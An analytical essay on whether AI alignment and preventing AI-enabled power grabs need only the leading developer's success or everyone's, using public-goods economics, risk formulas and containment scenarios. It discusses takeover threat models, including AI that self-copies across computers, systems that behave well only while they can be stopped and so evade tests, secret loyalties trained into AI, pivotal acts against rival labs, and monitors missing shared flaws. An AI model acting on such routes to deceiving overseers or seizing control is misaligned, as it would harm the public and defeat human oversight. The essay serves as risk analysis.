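# Whose success is enough: leading-actor and weakest-link conditions in AI alignment and in preventing AI-enabled power grabs

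## The two conditions and the claim that separates the two problems

AI alignment is the problem of keeping AI systems from pursuing something other than what their developers intend. Preventing AI-enabled power grabs means stopping people from using AI systems, often perfectly obedient ones, to take control of a state or another major institution. People who discuss these risks often assume that the two problems differ in whose success is enough. They think one careful leading developer could settle alignment for everybody, whereas a power grab remains possible as long as anyone able to attempt one is free to do so.

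Alignment here means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, whatever that is. A system that faithfully helps its owner overthrow a government is aligned in this sense, so solving alignment does not remove the danger of power grabs and may increase it. Some writers define alignment more broadly, as getting a system to act in the interests of humanity at large. Under that definition, most of the power-grab problem would be part of alignment, and comparing the two would make little sense.

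A power grab, such as a coup, takes place when a person or small group takes control of a state or other major institution by illegitimate means. Past coup leaders needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, but AI systems that do the work of soldiers and officials would make a human refusal matter less. People in a position to attempt a power grab include heads of state, military commanders and executives of AI companies. They could also use a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition that someone trains into an AI system so that it serves one person or group.

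A frontier project is an organisation, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI systems at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. The leader is the project furthest ahead, and the followers are the projects behind it. The leader's lead over a follower is the time that follower needs to reach the leader's present level. Other organisations and people also have access to capable systems, because some developers release open weights. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. Once a developer publishes them for download, as Meta did with its Llama models, anyone with enough computing power can run the model and retrain it, including to remove its safeguards.

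Under a leading-actor condition, it is enough for the most advanced developer to solve the problem, whatever the others do. Under a weakest-link condition, avoiding the harm requires preventing every actor who could cause it from doing so.

### Three ways of adding up contributions

The phrase "weakest link" comes from the economics of public goods, which are goods that one person can use without leaving less for others and from which nobody can shut anyone out. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the total of what people contribute. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in a 1983 paper, "From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot", that contributions can combine in other ways. Write $x_i$ for what person $i$ contributes and $X$ for the amount that everyone enjoys. Then:

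- Sum: $X = x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n$
- Weakest link: $X = \min(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n)$
- Best shot: $X = \max(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n)$

Hirshleifer's example of the minimum is Anarchia, a low-lying island whose inhabitants each build a dyke along their own stretch of coast. In Brooks's retelling in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, the whole island floods once the sea gets over the lowest dyke, so extra height anywhere else is wasted. Hirshleifer's example of the maximum is several missile-defence batteries firing at a single incoming missile. One hit saves the city, so only the best battery counts. The sum is the ordinary case, which Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates with a single city wall whose strength depends on the combined effort of all its builders.

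The three are worth distinguishing because people have different incentives under each. For the weakest-link case, Brooks reproduces a small textbook game. Two players each decide whether to contribute at a cost of 1, and each receives 2 only if both contribute. If both do, each gains 1. If only one does, that player loses 1 and the other gets nothing. Free riding (enjoying the good while others contribute) is impossible here because the good requires both contributions. But both contributing and neither contributing are stable outcomes, and a player who doubts that the other will contribute has good reason not to.

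Changing the payoffs gives the other two rules. Suppose one contribution is enough to give both players 2. A player who expects the other to contribute then gains 2 by not contributing and only 1 by contributing, so each hopes the other will contribute. For the sum, suppose each contribution takes 1 from the player who makes it and gives each player 0.8. Contributing then leaves a player 0.2 worse off than not contributing, whatever the other does, so neither contributes, although both would gain 0.6 if both did.

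Varian analyzes a more general version, with programmers and system administrators in mind. Person $i$ gains $v_i$ if a system holds and bears a cost of $c_i$ per unit of effort, for an expected payoff of $P(F(x))\,v_i - c_i x_i$. Here $P$ is the probability that the system holds, and $F$ is the sum of everyone's efforts, the minimum (weakest link) or the maximum (best shot). Each person has a level of effort beyond which more is not worth the cost, and that level rises with the ratio of benefit to cost, $v_i/c_i$. Under the sum, one person's effort can replace another's, unit for unit, so the person with the highest ratio does all the work, as also happens under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, people match one another's effort up to their own limit, so the person with the lowest ratio sets the level for everyone. If costs vary from person to person, a larger group is more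 likely to include somebody with a very low cost of effort, which helps under the sum, and somebody with a very high one, which hurts under the weakest link.

The theory predicts that free riding will be least under the weakest-link rule and greatest under best shot, and people in experiments behave roughly this way. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, reported that their results strongly confirmed the theory. However, their players moved in turn, and Varian shows that when the second player can see what the first has done, the bad weakest-link outcomes disappear and only the best one remains. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about actors who must choose without seeing what the others are doing, as rival AI developers often must.

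Brooks also found a flaw in the island example. An inhabitant could build a dyke around all of his own land, including the inland boundary. On a square island split equally between two owners, he would have to fortify three side-lengths instead of two, but water coming over his neighbour's low dyke could no longer reach his land. The minimum rule therefore holds only where nobody can wall themselves off from another party's failure. The same question is important for AI, because whether one developer's failure endangers everyone depends on whether anybody can keep the damage from spreading.

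### From dykes to global public goods

The economist Scott Barrett applied the scheme to goods that countries must supply without a world government to make them contribute. In his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), he lists the "technology of supply" among the features that make such a good easy or hard to provide. Some goods, such as eradicating a disease, need every country; others, such as a particle collider, need only one country or a consortium; and others, such as cutting greenhouse gas emissions, depend on the countries' combined contributions. Anomaly (2009), in a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, describes these as a spectrum from goods that need every country to goods that need only one.

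Sources differ on how reliably a country will supply a good that it could provide alone. The most favourable case in Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* is an asteroid on course for Earth, where the stakes are so high that one country would have reason to pay for deflecting it alone. Anomaly is less confident about goods of this type and expects undersupply, because leaders would rather have some other capable country bear the cost. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods gives a condition under which one country has reason to act alone. Suppose countries either supply a good or don't, the good costs $C$, and the country that gains most gets a benefit of $B_1$. If $B_1 > C$, that country has reason to supply the good by itself, as the United States did with polio vaccine. If only all countries' combined benefits exceed $C$, they have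 to coordinate. Deflecting an asteroid that would end human life clearly satisfies $B_1 > C$, but many useful projects don't.

Barrett adds that a treaty can help where contributions add up but may be the wrong instrument where every country must take part, as in the eradication of smallpox. Which countries must take part depends on the problem. Anomaly points out that climate policy can succeed without Monaco and Montenegro, whose emissions are too small to matter, while polio eradication cannot leave any country out. The weakest-link condition for AI is similarly qualified. It covers every actor *able* to cause the harm, and identifying those actors takes most of the effort.

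### Where AI safety falls

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and partner institutions, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues divide AI safety among all three types. They place shared standards for safety assessment under aggregate effort, because developers could otherwise move to places with lighter rules. They place basic safety capabilities and monitoring, wherever anyone develops or deploys AI, under weakest link, because unsafe development in one place could endanger people everywhere. They place breakthroughs in areas such as formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) under single best shot, because others could use a discovery once one group has made it.

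This classification sorts safety measures and does not assign alignment or power grabs to a type. The paper's definition of AI safety includes both accidents and misuse, so both problems fall somewhere within it. Still, the weakest-link entry is in tension with the common assumption that a safe leader is enough for alignment, since a safe leader is not enough if unsafe development anywhere can endanger everyone. Blomquist and colleagues support the entry with an analogy to disease surveillance but do not consider whether a leader with a safe system could deal with unsafe ones elsewhere, so the entry is better read as a starting hypothesis than as a finding.

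They are more persuasive on why the sorting matters. Focusing on particular firms wastes time and resources if a piece of safety work needs international coordination, and so does negotiating an international agreement if individual organisations can do the work themselves. They also worry that calling safety a global public good may dilute the responsibility of the leading developers and states, who have the most power to act. That worry is most convincing if alignment does depend on the leader.

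### The leader and the best shot

The leading-actor condition differs from all three of Hirshleifer's rules, though it is easily confused with the nearest one, best shot. Suppose the fourth-place project out of five frontier projects works out how to align its systems. That would solve the problem under a best-shot condition, but not under a leading-actor condition, because the most capable system in the world is still misaligned and will be the first to reach whatever level of capability makes misalignment catastrophic. The fourth project's discovery helps only if the leader adopts it in time.

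Let $s_i$ be 1 if project $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let project 1 be the leader. Best shot requires $\max(s_i) = 1$, the leading-actor condition requires $s_1 = 1$, and a weakest-link condition over the same projects requires $\min(s_i) = 1$. Since $\min(s_i) \le s_1 \le \max(s_i)$, the leading-actor condition is harder to meet than best shot and easier than weakest link.

The incentives are different too. In Hirshleifer's missile example, the outcome depends on the battery that shoots best, but in AI it depends on the most capable project, which can be mediocre at alignment. The leader isn't tempted to leave alignment to another project, because no other project can do it in the leader's place. But alignment takes money, slows the leader down or makes its systems less capable, which researchers call the alignment tax. If the tax slows the leader enough, a follower overtakes it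 and becomes the project whose success matters. The condition therefore applies to whichever project is in front when systems become dangerous, and nobody can be sure in advance which one that will be.

### The claim as an argument

The claim that power grabs are the harder problem seems to have no standard statement in print. Parts of it appear separately, mostly in online discussion, and the version below is a reconstruction. In it, "containment" means preventing the deployment of another actor's dangerous system, or stopping such a system from causing a catastrophe once it is running.

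1. If the leading project aligns its system, misaligned systems that other projects build will not cause a catastrophe, because the leader can contain them.
2. If even one actor able to carry out a power grab remains unconstrained, a power grab can still succeed, however tightly the others are bound.
3. Other things equal, it is easier for one particular actor to succeed than for something to constrain every actor.
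4. Therefore preventing AI-enabled power grabs is harder than solving alignment.

Premise 1 requires the leader to use an alignment method and then to keep other people's failures from doing harm. The common argument that a single responsible company could save everyone by finding a method and sharing it supports a different claim, that *discovering* a method is a best-shot problem. The essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* disputes that the leader would prevent the harm from others' failures. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. A developer with an aligned AGI might have to break into rival projects' software to sabotage them and then monitor the world to prevent new ones. The attempt could fail or escalate to nuclear war, and the people in charge might never dare to make it. AGI capable of improving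 itself might then spread until a disaster happened.

Premise 2 has a lot of intuitive support, and the standard illustration comes from terrorism. Kovenock and Roberson quote the IRA's message after it failed to kill the British prime minister Margaret Thatcher: "We only have to be lucky once." A government defending many targets is like the islanders, since one breach is enough for the defense to fail. But the islanders all want to stay dry, and the owner of the lowest dyke is at worst poor or careless, whereas somebody planning a coup wants the breach. The result that people rarely free-ride on a weakest-link good assumes that everyone values the good, so it offers little reassurance about power grabs.

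The weakest part of the argument is the step from the two conditions to the conclusion that one problem is harder. Premise 3 assumes that other things are equal, and they may well not be. Suppose the leader has a 30% chance of aligning its system, while each of five potential usurpers has a 90% chance of being unable to act, independently of the others. The chance that all five are unable to act is then about 59%, almost twice the leader's chance of success. These numbers are invented, and real attempts would hardly be independent, but they show that the comparison also depends on how difficult success is for each actor, which the two conditions don't specify.

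Under premises 1 and 2, an aligned leader can contain everyone else's misaligned systems, but a well-governed leader has no comparable ability to contain everyone else's power grabs. One possible reason for this difference is that the leader's own executives, and the government above them, are among the people who might seize power, and perhaps nobody is strong enough to contain them. Another is that a leader able to block every rival group would already hold much of the power that the effort was supposed to keep out of a few hands. If neither reason holds, a trustworthy leader might be enough for both problems, and the contrast between them would mostly disappear.

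## How to work out whose success is needed

The words "alignment" and "power grab" don't settle which condition applies. That depends on the particular harm and on who could cause it or stop it. Five questions, taken in order, help to work it out:

1. What exactly is the harm?
2. Who could cause it alone, and when?
3. Does causing it take a fixed level of capability, or an advantage over opponents?
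4. Would one actor's success stop another actor's failure from doing harm?
5. Are the actors' failures independent of one another?

The order matters because the harm determines which actors could cause it, and the chance of containing a failure depends on who fails and at what.

### The harm and the actors able to cause it

Catastrophes from misaligned AI differ greatly in what it would take to cause them. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, treats two outcomes as separate steps in his argument. In the first, misaligned AI systems seek power and together do, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage. In the second, they permanently disempower practically all of humanity. A single careless developer might conceivably cause the first, but the second would require beating everyone who resisted, including people with aligned AI systems of their own. An aligned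 leader might therefore be enough to prevent the disempowerment but not the damage. Misalignment would then have a leading-actor condition for disempowerment and a weakest-link condition for the damage.

This makes it easy to change the harm halfway through an argument. For example, someone might show that any of a dozen developers could release a system that does serious damage, then conclude that all twelve must succeed if humanity is to survive. Comparisons between alignment and power grabs are especially prone to this mistake. If success at alignment means that humanity keeps control of its future, while success at preventing power grabs means that no government anywhere falls to a coup, power grabs will look like the weakest-link problem only because toppling one fragile government is much easier than ending humanity's control of its future. A fairer comparison would be between losing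 control of the world to AI systems and losing it to a small group of people.

Once the harm is specified, the next step is to list the actors who could cause it alone. If a harm takes two actors working together, stopping either of them is enough. If it takes many small contributions, the sum rule applies, as it does to greenhouse gas emissions. Carlsmith describes a possible catastrophe of this kind, in which many uncoordinated AI systems misbehave and the harm adds up, although no single system or deployment causes the catastrophe. Neither a leading-actor nor a weakest-link condition fits that case.

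The list also needs the date when each actor becomes able to cause the harm. Carlsmith expects that once some actors can build AI systems capable enough to be dangerous in this way, more and more actors will be able to, unless somebody works to prevent it. While only the leader can cause the harm, its success is trivially enough. If the nearest follower becomes able to cause it nine months later, the leader's success is enough from then on only if the leader or someone else can deal with a failure by that follower. The condition for the same harm can therefore change over time.

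People often list too many actors whose success is needed. Many organisations train or adapt AI models, but an organisation's failure makes no difference if it could not cause the harm even by trying. The opposite error is to leave out an actor that could soon steal or copy a capable system. Both errors are easier to avoid if each name on the list comes with a date and a reason.

### Threshold harm and advantage harm

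Whether and when an actor joins the list depends on the kind of capability the harm requires. A threshold harm requires a fixed level of capability, while an advantage harm requires more capability than one's opponents have.

Releasing a pathogen is an example of threshold harm. Suppose that an AI system above a certain level of capability can guide someone with modest training through making and releasing a dangerous virus. That guidance is just as useful if somebody else has a better system. Every developer that keeps improving its systems will eventually reach that level, and one that is three years behind the leader will simply reach it three years later.

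A coup against a defended state is an advantage harm. Suppose plotters plan to use AI to break into military communications and direct drones against the government. Whether their system is good enough depends on what the government's systems can detect and block. A system that would have overwhelmed the defenders two years ago may fail today if the defenders' systems have improved enough since then.

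Writing $c_i$ for the capability of actor $i$, the two kinds of harm become possible when:

- Threshold harm: $c_i \ge T$, where $T$ is the fixed level
- Advantage harm: $c_i - d \ge m$, where $d$ is the defenders' capability and $m$ is the margin an attacker needs

Suppose the leader is at level 5, a follower is at level 3, and both gain one level a year. A harm that requires level 6 is then one year away for the leader and three years away for the follower. Now suppose the harm is a coup that instead requires a lead of one level over the defenders. If the defenders always have the leader's best systems, the follower stays three levels short. If they only have level 3 systems, the follower still falls short, but the leader is already two levels above them and could attempt the coup now. For an advantage harm, then, followers may never join the list of actors whose success is needed, and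 the leader may be the most dangerous actor on it.

Capability is not really a single number, and most harms mix the two kinds. Carlsmith doesn't use these terms, but he points out that the success of AI systems that seek power depends on both their absolute capability and the strength of the opposition. His example is hacking, where a system can be very skilled by today's standards and still fail against the security of its own time. If vaccines and controls on laboratory materials raised the level $T$ as fast as the followers advanced, a pathogen would behave like an advantage harm. A coup against a government with no effective defences behaves like a threshold harm. In practice, the kind of harm depends on whether defences improve faster or slower than the followers do.

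### Whether one actor's success protects against another's failure

Threshold harms seem to fit the weakest-link condition because everyone eventually reaches the threshold, but the condition also depends on whether others can contain one actor's failure. Just as Brooks's islander could wall off his own land, an aligned leader might be able to contain a follower's misaligned system.

Carlsmith calls this "correction" and gives examples of how much its difficulty can vary. A company that notices its AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut the system down. If a system has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world, removing it may be very hard. For a pathogen, containment would mostly have to come before the release, because an aligned AI system elsewhere would not undo the release. An answer to this question should therefore name the mechanism and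 when it works, rather than say only that "the good systems will keep the bad ones in check".

Containment is rarely certain or impossible, so it makes sense to treat it as a chance. Suppose the leader fails with chance $a$ and follower $i$ fails with chance $b_i$, where failing means producing something that causes the harm unless somebody contains it. (For a power grab, failing would mean that the people in charge attempt one.) If the leader has succeeded, it contains a failed follower with chance $s$. A follower then causes the harm only if it fails and containment fails too, which has chance $(1-s)b_i$. The chance that no follower causes the harm is the product of $1-(1-s)b_i$ over all the followers, provided that everything is independent. Adding the leader's own failure gives

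$$\text{Risk} = a + (1-a)\left[1 - \prod_i \bigl(1-(1-s)\,b_i\bigr)\right]$$

If $s=1$, every factor in the product is 1, so the square bracket is zero and the risk is $a$, which is the leading-actor condition. If $s=0$, the risk is $1-(1-a)\prod_i(1-b_i)$, the chance that at least one actor fails, which is the weakest-link condition. The two conditions are the ends of a single scale, and most real problems probably lie between them.

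Suppose the leader has a 10% chance of failing and each of four followers has a 20% chance. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

| Assumption | Risk |
| --- | --- |
| Containment always works ($s=1$, leading-actor condition) | 10% |
| Containment works 90% of the time, separately for each follower | 17% |
| Containment works 90% of the time, for all followers at once or for none | 15% |
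| Containment never works ($s=0$, weakest-link condition), and the followers all share one flaw | 28% |
| Containment never works, and all failures are independent | 63% |
| Any one success is enough (best-shot condition) | about 0.02% |

In the formula, the leader's failure is enough to cause the harm, so the risk can never be below $a$, and the best-shot figure has to be calculated separately. Under a best-shot condition, the harm happens only if all five actors fail, which has a chance of $0.1 \times 0.2^4$, or 0.016%. Mistaking a leading-actor condition for a best-shot one would therefore understate the risk in this example by a factor of more than 600.

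The risk rises quickly once containment is less than perfect. For the followers to add no more than one percentage point to the leader's 10% risk, containment would have to work about 98.6% of the time. If it works about 85% of the time, the followers add as much risk as the leader does. Being able to usually contain the followers therefore doesn't justify ignoring them.

Comparing how much the risk falls when the leader's chance of failure is halved with how much it falls when every follower's is halved shows whose success matters. If $s=1$, halving the leader's chance of failure cuts the risk from 10% to 5%, and halving the followers' chances has no effect. If $s=0$, halving the leader's chance cuts the risk only from 63% to 61%, but halving every follower's chance cuts it to 41%. At $s=0.9$, the results are nearly equal: the risk is about 12% after halving the leader's chance and 14% after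 halving the followers'.

Including actors who could not cause the harm inflates the calculated risk. If an analyst who assumes $s=0$ counts ten followers when only four of them could cause the harm, the formula gives a risk of 90% instead of 63%.

### Failures that come together

The 63% depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. If the four followers all use the same flawed method, they fail together or not at all. The chance that nobody fails is then $0.9 \times 0.8$, and the risk falls to 28%. If the leader shares the flaw too, so that it fails only in cases where the followers also fail, the risk falls to 20%.

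A shared flaw has the opposite effect under a best-shot condition, where one success is enough. If the followers share one flaw, the chance that everybody fails rises from 0.016% to 2%, and if the leader fails only when they do, it rises to 10%. Anyone who counts on having several projects to produce at least one success needs projects that are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

There are good reasons to expect projects' success at alignment to be somewhat correlated. Carlsmith notes that this can happen without any coordination between developers, because alignment may simply be easy or hard for everyone. If four projects each have a 20% chance of failure, each might fail through its own mistakes, or there might be a one-in-five chance that current methods don't work at all, in which case all four fail. Followers may also copy a method that has worked once, since a failed training run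 is expensive. But Carlsmith adds that if success takes substantial caution, more actors mean a greater risk that one of them will be incautious. Some will be overconfident in their systems, and others will accept more risk for profit or power. These differences tend to make failures less correlated.

Researchers have measured linked errors in language models, though in tasks far from alignment. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and used different architectures, which weakens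 the case for expecting the best projects to fail in different ways.

The same researchers then simulated hiring. Each firm used a language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings were independent, an applicant's chance of getting no interview from any of 20 firms would be $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%. In the simulation, around 20% of applicants got none. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of them may simply have been unsuitable, so shared error need not explain the whole gap. But it is wrong to multiply the separate chances whether the common cause is a flaw in the models or a weak application.

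*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports that models' forecasting errors are strongly correlated as well. Spiro asked three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which he compares with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. This probably exaggerates how much the models have in common, because he measures error as the predicted probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1 merely because neither knew anything. The models are also well behind the current frontier.

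*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects more generally to findings of this kind. Whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement the analyst expects and which models and questions the analyst includes. Difficult questions are the ones that many models get wrong, so an analyst who attributes shared mistakes to difficulty will find less excess agreement than one who doesn't.

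These correlations should not go into the risk formula, because wrong exam answers are not alignment failures. But the correlations do make independence a poor default assumption. Until there is better evidence, it is sensible to calculate both cases and give the range, which is 28% to 63% in the example with no containment.

Linked errors could also weaken containment. Kim and colleagues tested how well one model marks another's answers. The marking model accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one, so it overrates models less accurate than itself, sometimes by a wide margin when they come from the same company. If a leader used its own AI system to check the followers' systems, it might overlook the flaws they all shared. Containment would then be least reliable against the failures most likely to affect several followers at once, and the single number $s$ would not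 reflect this.

### Independent risks and the unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the term "unilateralist's curse" for situations in which several people could each take the same step on behalf of everyone, all of them want what is best for everyone, and they differ only in how they judge the step. In one of its examples, twenty countries are able to cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and does it anyway. Discussions of AI risk often use the term more broadly, for any danger that grows with the number of actors.

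In their model, the step has a true value $V^*$, which is negative if taking it would be a mistake. Each person sees that value plus a random error and acts if the result is positive. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that one person wrongly acts is $p = 1 - F(-V^*)$, and the chance that at least one of $N$ people does is $1-(1-p)^N$. If the true value is $-1$ and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, one person has about a 16% chance of acting wrongly, and a group of four has about a 50% chance that at least one member does. This can happen even if no one is reckless or biased. The most optimistic member's estimate determines whether anyone acts, and the larger the group, the further that estimate is likely to be from the truth.

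The risk formula also gives $1-(1-p)^N$ when $s=0$ and every actor has the same chance of failure, which is probably why people confuse the two ideas. But repeated independent risks don't require any disagreement. Suppose five developers are each about to train a system, and all of them know that each system has a 10% chance of being misaligned. The chance that at least one turns out misaligned is 41%, even though nobody has misjudged anything. The common picture of AI development as a series of draws from an urn containing some bad balls describes this kind of risk.

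One way to tell them apart is to ask what would happen if the actors shared everything they knew. In the example with four people, acting on the average of their estimates would cut the chance of a mistake from about 50% to about 2%, because their errors would largely cancel out. The five developers already agree, so sharing their estimates would not change the 41%. To lower it, they would have to make their systems safer, train fewer of them or find a way of containing the bad ones.

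Both problems can occur together. Every system that developers deploy may carry a real risk, and developers may also disagree about how large it is, so the developer who thinks the risk is smallest deploys first. The unilateralist's curse explains much less about power grabs, because someone planning a coup need not have misjudged the common good.

This limits what the remedies can do. Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, by an amount that cancels the bias. They could pool their information, each set a higher bar for acting, or leave the decision to a majority vote or an existing institution. In one version of the model, it is best for each of two people to act only if they estimate the step's value at more than 0.54, and for each of four only if they estimate it at more than 1. American microbiologists did something similar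 in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA (joining genetic material from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until their conference at Asilomar the following February. All of these remedies rely on people who would rather be corrected than get their way, which we can reasonably hope for from many scientists but have little reason to expect from usurpers.

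Deferring to the group has drawbacks even when everyone means well. Bostrom and colleagues admit that past experience doesn't clearly favour it, since dissidents and whistleblowers have often been right. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, emphasises this admission. This history is a strong objection to a general habit of conformity. The objection is weaker where a single mistake could be irreversible, because history contains few such cases, and people remember the dissidents who turned out to be right better than those who did harm.

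The curse also works in reverse when any one member of a group can block a step that needs everybody. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where one permanent member's veto can stop most resolutions. An agreement meant to satisfy a weakest-link condition would have the same problem if it took effect only once every frontier project had signed it, because a single developer who sincerely but wrongly thought it harmful could keep it from ever coming into force.

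## Whether an aligned leader can contain other developers' misaligned systems

Alignment has a leading-actor condition only if the leader can reliably contain the misaligned systems that other developers build. In the example with four followers, containment had to work almost 99% of the time before the followers' failures stopped adding much to the risk. People who think a leader could manage this disagree about how. The leader could destroy everyone else's ability to build dangerous AI. It could join other careful companies and governments in finding and blocking dangerous systems. Or it could count on aligned systems holding so much of the world's resources that misaligned ones never gain much influence. These plans differ greatly in the lead, resources and authority over other people's projects that they require.

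### A single decisive act

A "pivotal act" is one large action, taken with the help of a powerful AI system, that stops anyone else from building AI that could destroy the world. The usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips that developers use to train and run large AI systems. People who believe a pivotal act is necessary use this example as a rough measure of how much power one would take, but even they don't recommend it.

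They think it would take that much because a leader who builds a safe, weak system and stops there doesn't prevent a competitor from reaching the dangerous level six months later. Using AI to improve public debate about the risks might be worthwhile, but it wouldn't stop a competitor who ignored the debate. On this view, a system strong enough to stop everybody else could also kill everyone, and the leader has to align it. That makes the leader's task much harder than aligning a useful commercial product. In the risk formula, this plan raises $s$, the chance of containment, but it probably also raises $a$, the chance that the leader fails.

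The necessary lead depends on how fast the leader can act and how fast a follower can protect itself. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein modelled a closely related contest, in which the first powerful AI system tries to disable the second before the second has a defence. Let $L$ be the time by which the second system lags behind the first, $A$ the time the first needs to plan and carry out its attack, and $D$ the time the second needs to plan and set up its defence. The attack succeeds if

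$$A < L + D$$

In the model, both systems take the same time to become powerful, so that time cancels out. For a pivotal act, $L$ is the leader's lead. Suppose the lead is three months and a follower could protect itself in one month. An act that takes five months then fails, because the follower is safe after four. With a six-month lead, the follower is safe only after seven months, so the same act succeeds with two months to spare.

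Supporters of pivotal acts expect the available time to be short. One rough guess is that five other actors will be able to destroy the world within two years of the leader gaining that ability. The leader must act before the first of them can. The act must also stop projects that don't exist yet, which the two-system model leaves out.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that the inequality favours the attacker, since the defender has to make up its lag as well as prepare. In one of their examples, someone who expects a lag of months, and expects attacks and defences to take days, should put the chance that the first system shuts out the second at 92% or more. But the inequality helps a misaligned leader just as much as an aligned one. If each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned and the first one always wins, humanity has about a 10% chance. If many systems survive, about a tenth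 of them will be on humanity's side and may be able to protect it. For this reason they tentatively prefer many survivors, although they accept that people could die in a long conflict between AI systems.

The leader's lack of legal authority is an even bigger obstacle than its lack of time. No company has the right to destroy its competitors' chips, and a government that could order this at home could not lawfully order it in other countries. Supporters of pivotal acts admit that every one they know of is far outside what mainstream politics would consider. A leader would therefore probably have to act in secret or by force, which risks the escalation described earlier.

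A leader capable of a pivotal act would also have what Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world completely. Relying on a pivotal act to solve alignment would therefore increase the risk of a power grab. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider this danger in *Should there be just one western AGI project*, an essay on whether the United States should merge its AI projects, and they would rather prevent any project from gaining such an advantage. Regulators could oversee how the leader trains and deploys its systems, make it offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or require it to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. These measures would make a power grab by the leader less likely, but they would also remove the lead that a pivotal act depends on.

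### Careful actors working together

Containment could also be gradual and shared among several projects. In this scenario, some companies and governments take misalignment seriously and others don't. Supporters of this approach hope the careful ones together will always be strong enough to contain the careless ones. They compare this to a race through a minefield where any mine is big enough to endanger all the racers. The careful racers have to go fast enough to stay ahead of the others but slowly enough not to set off a mine themselves.

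Part of the work is to make dangerous systems rarer. Careful developers would put more into alignment than the market rewards, build convincing demonstrations of the risks, and make deals with one another so that nobody has to rush. They would share safety methods widely but guard model weights against theft, including by states. Governments would monitor the world for dangerous projects and stop them. The closest precedent is nuclear weapons, where the United States watches for secret programmes without asking permission and can respond with measures ranging from sanctions to cyberattacks and military strikes.

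Careful developers can also make dangerous systems less harmful by releasing their own powerful systems as soon as they are confident that these are safe. Other people can then use the safe systems to find and repair security holes before a misaligned system exploits them. It would also be harder for misaligned systems to earn money or win allies if they had to compete with safe systems of similar ability.

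Under this plan, no single member of the careful group needs a decisive lead, but the group as a whole must never fall behind. It needs security that can withstand a determined state, which is well beyond what most companies would pay for. Most of its authority has to come from governments, since only they can inspect a project without its developers' consent.

If the leader needs help from governments and several competitors to contain other developers' misaligned systems, its own success at alignment isn't enough. The governments also have to be willing to act, and the competitors have to cooperate. This is still much less demanding than a weakest-link condition, because a reckless minority can fail without causing a catastrophe. But success depends on a coalition that includes the leader, and people who describe alignment as a leading-actor problem often leave out the other members.

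Carlsmith gives some reasons to think that a coalition could succeed. A misaligned system that wants power needs computing resources, money, and either factories or people who will work for it. It has to get them while companies, banks and data centres are monitoring for unusual activity. Some of the things it might want to build, such as advanced chips, require plants that cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide. Even a system that outperforms the best individual experts may be unable to beat the best organisations, especially if they have aligned AI. Other misaligned systems may also get in its way, although they might cooperate with it instead.

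The advantage would disappear if nearly all of the most capable systems were misaligned and drove most scientific and economic growth. Carlsmith thinks humanity's position would then be tenuous, whether or not any single system dominated. So the coalition needs safe systems that do a large share of the work that gives their owners power.

Recognising which systems need containing is harder still. Developers who punish a system for dangerous behaviour may teach it to behave well only while people are able to stop it. Such a system would pass ordinary tests, earn its developer money and give nobody a reason to intervene. A government is unlikely to raid a profitable company over a suspicion that the company's own engineers can't confirm. So $s$ could be lowest for the misaligned systems that are best at concealment, which are probably the most important to stop.

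### Keeping most of the resources

The leader and its allies may not have to find or stop every misaligned system. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) describes a condition under which they could live alongside some of them. The assumption is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could use an analogous strategy to gain a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if it is useful for many different goals, as money and computing power are.

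The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In some games where an extra move can never hurt, the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy.

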